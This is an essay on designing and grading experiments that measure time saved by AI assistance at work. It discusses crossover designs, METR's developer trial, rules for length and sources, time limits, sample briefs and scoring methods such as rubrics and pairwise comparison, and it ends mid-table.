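Despite these complications, having each person work in both conditions improves precision, because a slow worker is slow in both and the slowness cancels out when the two times are compared. If log time has a standard deviation of 0.6 and a person's two times have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the two times has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √(2 × (1 − 0.5)) = 0.6. With 60 people, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.6 ÷ √60, or 0.077. The table compares the designs under the same assumptions.

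| Design | People | Task sets each | Standard error, log time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 60 | 1 | 0.155 |
| Baseline task, then random assignment, with regression | 60 | 2 | 0.134 |
| Separate groups | 120 | 1 | 0.110 |
| Coin flip for each set | 60 | 2 | about 0.095 |
| Crossover | 60 | 2 | 0.077 |

For a saving of 30%, the interval would now run from 19% to 40%, instead of from 5% to 48%. The researcher would need 240 people to get an interval that narrow with separate groups.

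Part of the gain comes from each person doing more work. The fair comparison is with 120 people who do one set each, since both designs use 120 sessions, and there the crossover lowers the standard error from 0.110 to 0.077. This reduction depends entirely on the correlation between a person's speeds on the two sets. If the correlation is zero, the crossover is no better than 120 separate people. At a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible when the two sets contain very similar tasks, the standard error falls to 0.049. The coin flip does a little worse than the crossover because on average it gives half the people the same condition twice.

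### Thirteen coordinators and 23 trial protocols

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) reports a small crossover study of extracting information from clinical trial protocols. Clinical research coordinators, who run drug trials at hospitals, have to find facts such as dosages, visit schedules and eligibility rules in protocols that can exceed 100 pages. The three researchers work for a company that built an AI system for this task.

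Thirteen coordinators each received two protocols, drawn at random from 23. For each protocol they completed a spreadsheet covering four categories of information, drawn at random from six. One spreadsheet started blank, and the AI system had already filled in the other for the coordinator to check and correct. The order of the two tasks was also random.

The coordinators took 121 minutes on average with AI and 168 without it, a saving of 28%. The medians were 90 and 150 minutes, which is where the paper's summary gets its saving of at least 40%. In a paired test, based on each coordinator's own difference, the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI was 0.008 if AI made no difference. The test was one-sided, so it did not allow for the possibility that AI slows people down, and the usual two-sided version would give about 0.016. That is still decent evidence from 13 people,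 and splitting them into separate groups of six and seven would have been very unlikely to produce it.

The randomisation could have been tighter, though. A coordinator might extract the visit schedule from a short protocol with AI and the side-effect rules from a long one without it. Over the whole study, coordinators did the general information category 8 times with AI and 11 times without, and the visit schedule 7 times with AI and 5 times without. These imbalances don't bias the result, because they arose by chance, but they add noise to a very small study. Babaeipour and colleagues could have removed this noise by pairing the coordinators. Both members of a pair would get the same two protocols and the same four categories, and each would use AI on the protocol that the other did without it. The 14 coordinators would form seven pairs, and differences in difficulty between protocols and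 between categories would cancel within each pair.

The analysis of quality has a different problem. AI raised the scores by about half a standard deviation, but the test behind that figure treats the 97 completed categories as independent results. The researchers randomised the use of AI only 26 times, once for each protocol that a coordinator worked on, so the three or four categories from one protocol share an assignment. An analysis should use the units that were randomised, because using smaller ones makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

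### Matching the sets

Matching the task sets is useful even though counterbalancing can cancel a difference of any size between them. The cancellation works only if the groups are still equal in size at the end, and people drop out. A large difference also adds noise if the researcher runs a simple paired test with no term for the task set. And some experiments can't be counterbalanced, for instance when a small team does one batch of work with AI and compares it with another batch done without it.

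Randomly splitting a small number of tasks often produces two sets that take different amounts of time. Suppose the natural log of task time has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a researcher randomly splits eight tasks into two sets of four. The average of four tasks has a standard deviation of 0.5 ÷ √4 = 0.25, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √2 ≈ 0.35. Since e^0.35 ≈ 1.42, a difference of one standard deviation means that one set takes about 42% longer than the other, and about a third of random splits will differ by more than that.

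In the team's trial, such a gap is enough to hide or exaggerate the time saved by AI. If AI saves 30% and the harder set is done with AI, the measured time is 0.70 × 1.42 = 0.99 of the time without it, so the saving disappears. If the easier set is done with AI, the saving looks like 51%. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because they all do the same unequal sets. Only more tasks, better matching or swapping which set is done with AI will help.

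To match the sets, the researcher needs to estimate how long each task takes without AI, ideally from a pilot in which a few people do all the tasks. Five people are enough for a useful estimate. With the variation between people assumed above, sets matched on the pilot times will typically differ by about 13% in true difficulty. But five people doing eight tasks each is a lot of work to pay for before the experiment starts.

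A much less expensive method is to have experts in this kind of work estimate how many minutes each task takes, preferably before anyone has formed the sets, so that they have no reason to adjust their estimates to make the sets look equal. If participants bring their own tasks, only they can make the estimates. In the METR trial of early 2025, programmers' forecasts for the tasks they did without AI had a correlation of 0.59 with the time the tasks took. Matching on forecasts of that quality helps somewhat, but sets that match perfectly on the forecasts will still typically differ by about a third in the time they take, compared with 42% for unmatched sets.

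Using the estimates, the researcher sorts the tasks by expected time, pairs neighbours, and flips a coin within each pair to decide which task goes to set A. Suppose there are eight tasks with pilot times of 20, 22, 30, 33, 45, 48, 70 and 76 minutes. There are 70 ways to choose four of them for set A. In the most uneven split, one set gets the four shortest tasks and takes 105 minutes, while the other takes 239. Pairing leaves only 16 ways, and the most uneven of these has totals of 165 and 179 minutes, a gap of 8%.

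Tasks in a pair should also be of the same kind, a memo with a memo and a spreadsheet with a spreadsheet. Just as important, the model should do about equally well on both. Two memos that each take a person half an hour are a poor match if the model writes one perfectly and misreads the source material for the other. The AI effect then differs between the sets, and swapping the sets between conditions won't reveal it. Researchers can avoid such pairs by using the results of the model's trial run on each task before the experiment.

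### A coin flip for every task

When participants do their own work, the researcher can't swap task sets between conditions, because nobody else can do a participant's tasks and nobody does a task twice. The researcher can still randomly assign each person's tasks to be done with or without AI. METR's early 2025 trial is the best-known experiment of this kind.

Becker and colleagues looked for programmers who regularly contributed to large, mature open-source projects. Fifty-one people registered interest, the researchers selected about 20, and 16 took part. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The participants worked on bugs and features that they wanted to deal with anyway.

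Each programmer first listed tasks, splitting any that would take more than about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. After the tasks and forecasts were recorded, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. This order matters because people who know that a task comes with AI may describe it more ambitiously or break it into more pieces, and the two conditions would then no longer contain the same kind of work. The programmers did the tasks in whatever order they liked, usually recording their screens, sent the code to a colleague for review, and reported how long they had spent before and after the review. Where AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

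The coin flips produced 136 completed tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The programmers had predicted that AI would save time, and the experts surveyed predicted even larger savings. On average, 34 economists predicted 39% less time and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38% less. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI allowed, and METR gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for this slowdown.

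Early on, the researchers tried a method closer to pairing, randomising 25 tasks in blocks to increase precision. The programmers' task lists were too short for this, so the researchers switched to coin flips. The result without those 25 tasks is 20%. Blocking requires a pool of similar tasks, and people's real work tends to arrive a few items at a time.

### Adjusting for harder tasks

Dividing the average time for tasks with AI by the average for tasks without gives a 34% increase, rather than 19%. Becker and colleagues explain that the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in the AI condition. Before the flips, the programmers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the others.

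That 9% gap is large enough to distort the estimate when the effect in question is 19%, even though it is not statistically significant (p = 0.28). The paper takes the lack of significance as a sign that the randomisation worked, which it did. But the test only assesses whether chance could have produced the gap, and we already know it did because the assignment was random.

To correct for it, the researchers fitted this regression:

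log(Tᵢ) = α + β × AIᵢ + δ × log(Fᵢ) + εᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the time that task i took, and AIᵢ is 1 if the programmer could use AI on it and 0 if not. Fᵢ is the forecast of the time without AI, εᵢ is whatever the other terms don't explain, and α sets the general level. δ measures how strongly actual times follow the forecasts, and β measures the effect of AI on tasks with the same forecast. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a change of +19% corresponds to β ≈ 0.17.

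In a regression like this, the raw difference in average log time equals β plus δ times the difference in average log forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the raw difference is 0.25, the average log forecast is 0.10 higher for the assisted tasks, and δ is 0.8. Then 0.08 of the raw difference comes from harder tasks and 0.17 from AI. The adjustment reduces the estimated slowdown from 28% to 19%.

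The adjustment also makes the estimate more precise, since the forecast explains much of the variation in how long tasks take. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 in log time, so the estimate from 16 people and 246 tasks was about as precise as that of the hypothetical crossover with 60 people.

Researchers can safely adjust for the forecasts only because the programmers made them before the coin flip. Anything people record afterwards may itself be a result of the AI. The programmers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Adjusting for code length would mean comparing long AI-assisted changes with unassisted changes that were equally long for other reasons, which would remove part of the AI's effect from the estimate.

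Harder tasks may explain only part of the gap between 34% and 19%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed the public data and found that the same 246 tasks support a slowdown of 19% or 24% after adjustment, depending on how one summarises them. A regression on log time compares typical ratios, giving short and long tasks equal weight. The ratio of average times gives long tasks more weight, and Lijo prefers it because managers want to know how many hours the team spends. The two agree if AI shifts all times by the same proportion, which Becker and colleagues assume when they convert β into a change in time. If AI also makes times more variable, with an occasional task that takes a whole afternoon, the ratio of averages is higher. On this reading, the imbalance accounts for the drop from 34% to 24%, and the choice of summary accounts for the drop from 24% to 19%. All three figures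 show a slowdown, so the choice hardly matters for this trial, but a study should name its summary before it sees the data.

### Was the slowdown an artefact of the trial?

The result surprised nearly everyone, including the researchers, who considered 21 possible explanations. Some concern the programmers or the AI of the time, but the ones that matter for study design concern the experiment itself.

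The programmers chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI. If they did the unassisted tasks while fresh and the AI tasks when tired, AI would look slower than it is. None of them reported doing so, but Becker and colleagues say they can't rule it out, and it is the most obvious gap in the design. A researcher could close it by randomising the order along with the condition, though the work would feel somewhat less natural.

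People who know they are in a study of AI may also use it more than they normally would. Several programmers said they sometimes did this, but those who said they had used AI as usual were slowed down too, with no clear difference between them and the rest. Tasks may also have grown because AI made extras such as better documentation easier to add, so that programmers took longer but delivered more. If so, the programmers who noticed this in their own work should have been slowed down more than the others. They were slowed down less, although this evidence relies on their own account.

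The most common objection was that the programmers lacked experience with Cursor, which only 44% had used before. The researchers found a similar slowdown after leaving out each programmer's first eight tasks with AI, and no improvement over the first 50 hours of use. Only one programmer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience, and that person worked about 25% faster with AI, a result many readers emphasized. A second programmer later corrected an earlier answer, reporting over 100 hours of experience before the trial. That programmer had been slower with AI, and including both in the group reduces the speedup to roughly zero. With 16 people in the study, one wrong questionnaire answer can change the conclusion about a subgroup.

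All 16 programmers worked both with and without AI, so the trial's control group consists of tasks rather than people, and 110 tasks is a respectable number. The small number of programmers limits how far the result holds for other programmers. The main interval treats the tasks as the sample. When the researchers also resampled the programmers, to allow for the chance of having recruited these 16 and not others, the interval became somewhat wider, and its lower end was only two percentage points above zero. I think the trial is good evidence that AI didn't save these people much time, and weaker evidence that it slows down experienced programmers in general.

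A study participant and a commenter also argued about this in the LessWrong discussion of *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The commenter suspected the participant of looking for reasons to dismiss a study that contradicted their own memory. The reply was that the result was valid for a selected kind of task and the models of early 2025, and that the trouble would come from people who applied it more widely. Both points seem right. A trial in which each task is done only once also can't show on what share of tasks AI helped, and Lijo's calculation only narrows that share to between 3% and 82%.

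Randomising tasks has another drawback, which has since grown. Everyone who joins has to accept doing about half their work without AI, and METR found in its late-2025 follow-up that many programmers no longer would. One alternative METR lists is to randomise the programmers instead, so that each uses AI for all their tasks or for none. Programmers would then have less reason to hold back the tasks they most want AI for. But those assigned to work without AI would have to do so for weeks and would be more likely to refuse, and the estimate would be much less precise. Suppose that programmers' average log times have a standard deviation of 0.4, even after adjusting for forecasts. The difference between two groups of eight would then have a standard error of 0.2 from that source alone, two and a half times that of the whole trial, and giving each person more tasks would not reduce it.

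## Setting length, sources and other requirements for the deliverable

People in both conditions should get an identical written brief, except for the line saying which tools they may use. If the brief is vague, they may still produce different things, because AI makes it easy to add text and code. Suppose a researcher asks only for "a memo recommending one of the two depots". Someone working alone writes 350 words in 45 minutes. Someone with AI submits 1,100 words in 35 minutes, including an unwanted three-year forecast. The assisted memo took 22% less time, or 75% less time per word, but neither figure measures how much time AI saves on the memo the manager needed.

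People's understanding of the goal can change how they use AI. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, randomly assigned whether people could use AI and whether they earned bonuses for originality or for technical quality. In one experiment, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Among those with AI, the people rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches and kept less of the AI's text verbatim. A second experiment, in which 200 people wrote short stories, had results in the same direction, but the difference in variety could be due to chance.

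### Length

Researchers can set an exact length, a range, a maximum or a minimum, or leave the length open.

| Rule | Effect on time | Padding | Effect on grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 400 words | Adds trimming or stretching at the end, which AI does quickly | Some, to reach the number | Length plays no part |
| 360 to 440 words | Adds a little trimming | Little | Length plays almost no part |
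| At most 440 words | People can save time by writing less | Little, though AI can fill the space for free | Thin answers may lose marks |
| At least 360 words | People can go on as long as they like | AI users can add text at no cost | Longer answers may gain marks |
| No limit | Depends on how much each person chooses to write | The most | Graders compare different products, and often favour the longer one |

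*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, a pilot by Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), set a minimum essay length but no maximum, which made its results on time hard to interpret. The researchers randomly assigned 24 students to three groups of eight and asked each student for an essay of at least 300 words. Students without AI averaged 22.5 minutes, those limited to three short exchanges with a chatbot averaged 27.8, and those with unlimited access averaged 30.4. Grades did not differ by more than chance could explain. AI may have slowed the students down, or they may have used it to write longer or more polished essays. A maximum length could have ruled out longer essays as an explanation.

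Most of the briefs in Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) contain a range. In this experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, either without AI or with one of 13 language models.

| Study | Deliverable | Words allowed | Longest allowed ÷ shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merali | Report on building a factory in Greece | 500 | 1.0 |
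| Merali | Memo on a test of website designs | 250–300 | 1.2 |
| Jo and Raghavan | Sales pitch | 100–125 | 1.25 |
| Merali | Plan for introducing AI at an investment firm | 300–400 | 1.33 |
| Jo and Raghavan | Short story | 250–350 | 1.4 |
| Merali | Memo on a public relations crisis | 350–500 | 1.43 |
| Christenson and colleagues | Essay | 300 or more | No limit |

If the brief allows 350 to 500 words, one participant can write 43% more than another and still follow the rule. If people with AI end up near the top of the range and people without it near the bottom, much of the original problem returns. A range of about 10% either side of a target is narrow enough to prevent this, and most people can meet it without counting every word. The brief should also state whether headings, tables and references count.

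Researchers need to decide in advance what happens to work outside the length range. Jo and Raghavan gave story writers who missed it five extra minutes to fix the length, then accepted whatever they had. This is better than discarding the work, because people without AI may miss the range more often, and those left in that group would be the better writers. It also helps to record each final word count, as Christenson and colleagues did, and to publish the averages for both conditions next to the times so readers can see whether the two groups wrote the same amount.

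### Sources

The brief also has to specify which sources participants may use. One option is a closed pack, which contains every permitted document. Merali used one for the report in which consultants had to judge whether Greece suited a new textile factory. They were told to use only two reports by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and to give exact figures, which a grader can look up in those reports. The drawback is that a closed pack removes the search for good sources, which is often a large part of the work.

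Letting participants research on the open web keeps that part of the work in the experiment, but makes the results harder to compare. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK government, is a good example. Between January and March 2024, two junior researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One worked without AI, and the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two AI tools for finding papers. Both had been at the organisation for about two years and had written evidence reviews before.

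Egan and colleagues gave both researchers the same written briefing, main search terms, rules for including studies, meeting schedule and detailed write-up templates. Studies qualified if they were in English, were published since 2000 and gave evidence on businesses in the UK or similar countries. Each researcher had the same amount of reserved time but could use more or less.

| Stage | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change in time |
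|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for studies | 23 | 16 | −30% |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 | +40% |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 | −56% |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 | −43% |
| Revising after feedback | 18.25 | 27 | +48% |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 | −23% |

The two reviews cited 20 and 22 studies, but only four were in both. Half of the studies in the AI-assisted review were about the UK, compared with a fifth in the other. Each review described six ways technology affects growth, and four of these were similar. Egan and colleagues judged the finished reviews similar in quality, though staff who commented on the drafts knew which was which, and one compared the AI-assisted draft to an "undergrad essay".

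Egan and colleagues acknowledge that, with one person in each condition, nobody can tell how much of the 27-hour difference came from AI rather than from the researchers themselves. They suggest that a future study give both researchers the same set of papers, to measure AI's effect on analysis and synthesis more cleanly. Searching could then be a separate task, scored by how many studies from an agreed list each person finds.

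### Making claims traceable

A rule such as "cite at least five sources" does little by itself, because AI can add five references in seconds. It works better combined with a requirement to cite a document and page for every factual claim. Participants then have to find the passage behind each claim, which takes longer if they have not read the source.

In an invented example, a memo takes 40 minutes to draft without AI and 10 minutes with it, a saving of 75%. If the memo must cite page numbers for its sources, the person working without AI needs another 10 minutes to note them, since they took the facts from those pages. The person with AI needs another 20 minutes to find and read the passages behind the AI's claims. The times are now 50 and 30 minutes, a saving of 40%. Which figure is more useful depends on whether the memo's readers would need the claims checked.

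The UK comparison shows some of this shift from drafting to checking. With AI, analysis and synthesis took 33.5 hours instead of 66.5, while selection and revision took 41 hours instead of 28.25. Some of the extra time went on checking the AI's decisions about which papers to include. Claude once reported that a study did not cover the UK, when a footnote showed that it did. But much of the revision dealt with style and the lack of a connecting argument, so not all the extra time was spent checking facts.

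Merali's results are also consistent with this. Five of the nine tasks had all their information in the brief. For three of the other four, participants had to take figures from long IMF documents, and the fourth required a project chart. Access to AI raised grades by 0.82 points out of seven on the five self-contained tasks and by 0.27 on the other four. The smaller gain and the difference between the two gains could both be due to chance. Participants could use the AI only through a simple text chat, so a current assistant that reads whole documents would probably help more with the IMF tasks.

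Someone then has to check the citations, in the same way for both conditions. The checker looks up each source to see whether it exists, then reads the cited passage to see whether it supports the claim, since a real paper can be cited for a claim it does not make. Checking every citation takes a long time, but a random sample is often enough. If 10% of a memo's citations are false, checking five has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding at least one false citation, which is too unreliable for judging a single memo. Checking five in each of 30 memos per condition, however, gives 150 citations per condition, enough to estimate the rate of false citations with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points (somewhat more if a few careless people account for most of the errors).

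### Code and analyses

A programming brief needs acceptance criteria, the conditions that code must meet before it counts as done. The simplest criterion is passing a set of automated tests. Peng and colleagues used only tests for their web server, which was enough because nobody would maintain the program. On real projects, code can pass its tests before it is finished. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that AI agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main function of a change right but left out important documentation and tests, or broke the project's style rules. If passing the tests is the only criterion, the results leave out the time needed to complete such code.

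In Becker and colleagues' trial, the measured time included corrections made after a colleague's review, which took about as long in both conditions. A few changes had not been reviewed or merged when the trial ended, so the researchers filled in the average post-review time for the same condition. Review makes the result more realistic, but the reviewer's mood and workload also affect the measurement. A researcher who writes the tasks can reduce this effect by having the same reviewer check work from both conditions, using a written checklist and not knowing who used AI. Keeping some tests hidden also helps, because it catches code that passes only the visible ones, whether a person or the AI wrote it.

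Data analyses have four parts worth specifying separately: the numerical answer, the code or spreadsheet that produced it, the chart and the written interpretation. The numerical answer alone is not enough. In one of Merali's tasks, an online grocer has tested four checkout pages, and the analyst must calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of visitors who bought something on each page, then recommend one page or none.

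| Page | Visitors | Share who bought | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 1,000 | 12.5% | 10.4% to 14.6% |
| B | 1,000 | 14.2% | 12.0% to 16.4% |
| C | 3,000 | 14.1% | 12.9% to 15.3% |
| D | 250 | 13.9% | 9.6% to 18.2% |

The researcher can mark the intervals (calculated here with the standard formula) against an answer key. But someone who gets all four right may still recommend page B because it has the highest share, even though any lead the new pages have over the current one could easily be due to chance. The researcher can catch that mistake only by reading the written interpretation.

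With the code, the researcher can rerun the analysis and check whether it gives the reported number. The brief should name the quantity on each axis of the chart, or people with AI may hand in a dashboard where one bar chart would do. It should also define its terms. In another of Merali's tasks, analysts calculated the correlation between inflation and growth across "European countries". A single country with very high inflation can change such a correlation considerably, so the brief should list the countries, unless the researcher wants to see how people deal with the ambiguity.

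### When nobody fixes the output

Some large experiments set no tasks and instead count what people produce in their jobs. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies randomly chose who got GitHub Copilot, or who got it first. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks a week (standard error 10 percentage points, 95% interval about 6% to 46%). The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the electronics manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero.

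A completed task here means a pull request, and a developer can split the same work into more pull requests. If the average pull request became 21% smaller after developers got Copilot, a 26% rise in the number of pull requests would mean no extra work. Becker and colleagues make this criticism of field studies that count pull requests, commits (saved sets of changes) or lines of code. Lines of code are the easiest to inflate. Programmers in Becker and colleagues' own trial wrote more lines with AI, but the tasks were already fixed, so the extra code could not count as extra output.

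Cui and colleagues reply that a company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. They compare developers within the same company, which matters because Accenture's developers completed 0.13 pull requests a week before the trial and Microsoft's 0.86. But AI could change those habits. At Microsoft, commits rose by 18% and pull requests by 27%. This implies about 7% fewer commits per pull request, which would fit somewhat smaller pull requests, but both estimates are so noisy that the difference could easily be chance. Reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, so there is no sign that quality fell at Microsoft. The highest weekly count for a Microsoft developer was 892 pull requests, which can't be 892 ordinary pieces of work.

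What researchers measure can matter more than the size of the trial. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site, by matching each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. After adopting AI agents that edit code alongside them, developers wrote 741% more lines of code and opened 65% more pull requests, but published only 20% more releases (finished versions of a program). Demirer and colleagues think human work such as reviewing holds back the later stages. Wordier code and smaller units of work would produce a similar pattern, and the study was not a randomised experiment, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

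Still, there is a good case for field counts. Cui and colleagues observed thousands of people doing their normal work for months, without having to invent a task or pay participants to do it. If developers use the time they save to take on another project, a count of completed work can include it, whereas an experiment with a fixed task only records that they finished early. Researchers can also fix many of the problems with counts, for example by reporting the size of each pull request and asking reviewers who don't know the condition to rate how much work a random sample contains. Counts are least trustworthy where managers reward them, as at the company He and colleagues studied, which had a target for pull requests.

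### Time limits and the end of the task

Time limits keep costs predictable, but a tight limit hides part of AI's effect. Suppose four people would need 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes to write a memo without AI and half as long with it, a saving of 50%. A 30-minute limit cuts the average without AI from 35 minutes to 27.5 but leaves the average with AI at 17.5, so the measured saving falls to 36%. It also leaves two of the memos written without AI unfinished. The limit should be long enough that nearly everyone in a pilot finishes without AI.

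Jo and Raghavan gave people 20 minutes to write the story, plus five more if they were outside the word range. Writers without AI averaged 20.6 minutes, so at least one in nine must have used extra minutes, and probably many more did. Those with AI averaged 18.6 minutes, only 10% less, although 91% of them asked the AI for at least one complete draft. Jo and Raghavan attribute the small saving to the bonuses and to the effort of reading and revising the AI's text, but the time limit may also have contributed. They also required at least five minutes of writing, to make people take the task seriously. This is a reasonable way to screen out careless work, but it can hide the time saved by people who would otherwise paste in a good draft and finish in two minutes.

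An experiment can count a task as finished when the participant submits it, when it passes fixed checks, or when a reviewer accepts it. This choice can greatly change the measured time saving. In the UK comparison, the AI-assisted researcher finished a first draft in 63.5 hours and the other researcher in 99.5, a saving of 36%. The saving fell to 23% when revisions were included, because the clients at two government departments thought the AI-assisted draft was weaker and it needed more work. If experimenters stop timing at submission, they miss any time that someone else spends on repairs.

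When participants decide for themselves when their work is done, a minimum standard discourages them from submitting poor work just to finish. Merali paid $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 for a grade of five or more out of seven, but nothing for a grade of zero or one, which usually meant that someone had ignored the instructions or used a bot. Fewer than 5% of submissions received a zero or one. Researchers should use the standard to decide payment, but still report how many submissions failed it in each condition.

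### Three model briefs

These briefs are examples with invented companies and data. Each would end with one more line stating which tools are allowed, and only that line would differ between conditions.

A writing brief:

> You are an analyst at a delivery company. Write a memo of 360 to 440 words to the operations manager, recommending which of two depots to expand. Use only the two pages of figures and customer complaints in the pack. Support your choice with at least three figures, giving the page and line for each, and state the best argument against it. References do not count towards the length. Do not add attachments. You have 60 minutes and may submit earlier. To finish, press "Submit", which works only if the memo is within the word range.

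A programming brief:

> The folder contains a frozen copy of a booking program. When a booking runs across the change to summer time, the program shows the wrong end time. Correct this without changing anything else the program does. All existing tests must pass, and so must a hidden set. Add one test that fails on the old code and passes on yours, and update the paragraph about times in the user guide. Submit a single pull request with a description of up to 100 words. A maintainer will accept it or return it with comments. You are finished when the maintainer accepts it. You have up to four hours of working time, including any corrections.

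A data analysis brief:

> The file contains two years of orders from five sales regions. Find the region whose total sales, in pounds, grew fastest from the first year to the second. Submit four things: the region's name and its growth as a percentage to one decimal place; the script or spreadsheet that calculates this from the original file; one bar chart showing the growth of all five regions; and 150 to 180 words telling the sales director what you did to the data and how far to trust the answer. Use no other data. You have 90 minutes and may submit earlier. You are finished when you have uploaded all four parts.

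## Scoring the quality of the work

A memo, a corrected program and a data analysis need different kinds of scoring. Five methods are common, and most experiments need more than one.

| Method | What the grader does | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Runs the code and counts the tests it passes | Programs with a clear specification | Misses anything nobody wrote a test for |
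| Answer key | Compares the answer with the known one | Closed data questions | Ignores the reasoning |
| Rubric | Checks the work against a written list of criteria | Memos, reports, interpretations of data | Rewards only what is on the list |
| Overall rating | Gives one score, say from 1 to 7 | Work that depends on how its parts fit together | Graders use the scale differently |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two pieces on the same task | The same kind of work, when a scale is hard to agree on | Doesn't show whether either piece is good |

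### Answer keys, rubrics and overall ratings

In the data analysis brief, participants have to give a region's growth to one decimal place. If the right answer is 12.4%, they may write 12.4%, 0.124 or "about 12%", so the researcher should decide beforehand which of these count. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from a company that compares AI models, describes a two-step check. A fixed rule passes any answer that equals the correct value in the required unit and precision, and a judge, here a language model, decides on the rest. Because the rule never fails an answer, nobody loses the mark for an odd format alone.

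A memo needs a rubric. For the depot memo, it might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends one depot clearly | 1 |
| Gives at least three figures, all matching the pack | 3 |
| Gives page and line for each figure | 1 |
| The recommendation follows from the figures | 3 |
| States the best argument against it | 2 |

Any careful person can check the figures, but scoring the last two rows requires someone who knows the business. The points reflect a judgement about what matters, and researchers can bias the result by changing them later. If the AI users' memos are well argued but badly sourced, moving two points from one row to another may create or remove an AI effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends registering the criteria before collecting data and applying the same ones to both conditions.

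The method of combining criteria into a score also matters. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work in which each task has 44 to 90 pass-or-fail criteria, with a median of 55. A document that meets 54 of 55 criteria scores 98% if the score is the share met, and zero if all are required. Artificial Analysis uses the strict rule for its main figure, and also gives zero for any serious invented claim. Strict scoring suits legal work, where one false statement can ruin a document. But in an experiment with 60 people, it discards most of the information about who did better, so it's more useful to make the share of criteria met the main result and report serious errors separately.

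Work can earn most of the points on a rubric and still be unusable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65% on a rubric for real tasks at Epoch AI. In a later test by Hong, no model met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Overall ratings, like the 1 to 7 scale that Noy and Zhang's graders used, are quick and can catch faults that no list anticipates, such as a memo that meets every criterion but would still irritate the manager. However, some graders score more generously than others. If one grader's scores average 5.2 and another's average 3.9, and the first happens to receive most of the assisted memos, the allocation alone can add up to 1.3 points to the measured benefit of AI. Giving each grader the same number of memos from each condition removes this error for the same reason that swapping task sets does.

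### Choosing the better of two

Graders who disagree about what a score of 5 means may still agree on which of two memos is better. The best-known use of such comparisons is GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI built to test AI models. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and that a typical task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request and reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as the human expert or better in 47.6% of comparisons.

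Even with that much effort, the experts' verdicts agreed only 71% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Two people choosing "win" or "loss" by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

GDPval compares an AI working alone with a person working alone, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI assistance, but its grading method also works in an experiment that does. With 30 memos from each condition, an assisted memo can be paired with an unassisted one in 900 ways. Graders might judge 150 of these pairs, with each memo appearing in five. If the assisted memo wins 62% of the time, counting ties as half, and quality follows a bell curve in both groups, the AI effect is about 0.43 standard deviations. Graders' mistakes pull the share of wins towards 50%, so the true effect is probably larger. The 150 verdicts cover the work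 of only 60 writers, so the confidence interval has to reflect that smaller sample.

GDPval is still in use, mostly with models as judges. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which language models compare the deliverables and the results are converted to Elo ratings, as in chess. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and two other models are within ten points of it, well inside the margin of error of about 26. The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Under the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over that model means winning about 82% of comparisons. Since the reference point is another model, the ratings don't show how any model compares with a professional.

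### Tests and full review of code

Automatic tests are cheap, fast and identical for everyone, and they suit a task like Peng and colleagues' web server, but they miss a lot on real projects. METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured how much, using 18 tasks from two of the projects in Becker and colleagues' trial. An AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests that the human programmers had written for their own solutions. Its code passed all of those tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

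METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that all of them, including the four that had passed the tests, needed much more work before the project could accept them.

| Problem | Share of 11 submissions that failed the tests | Share of 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
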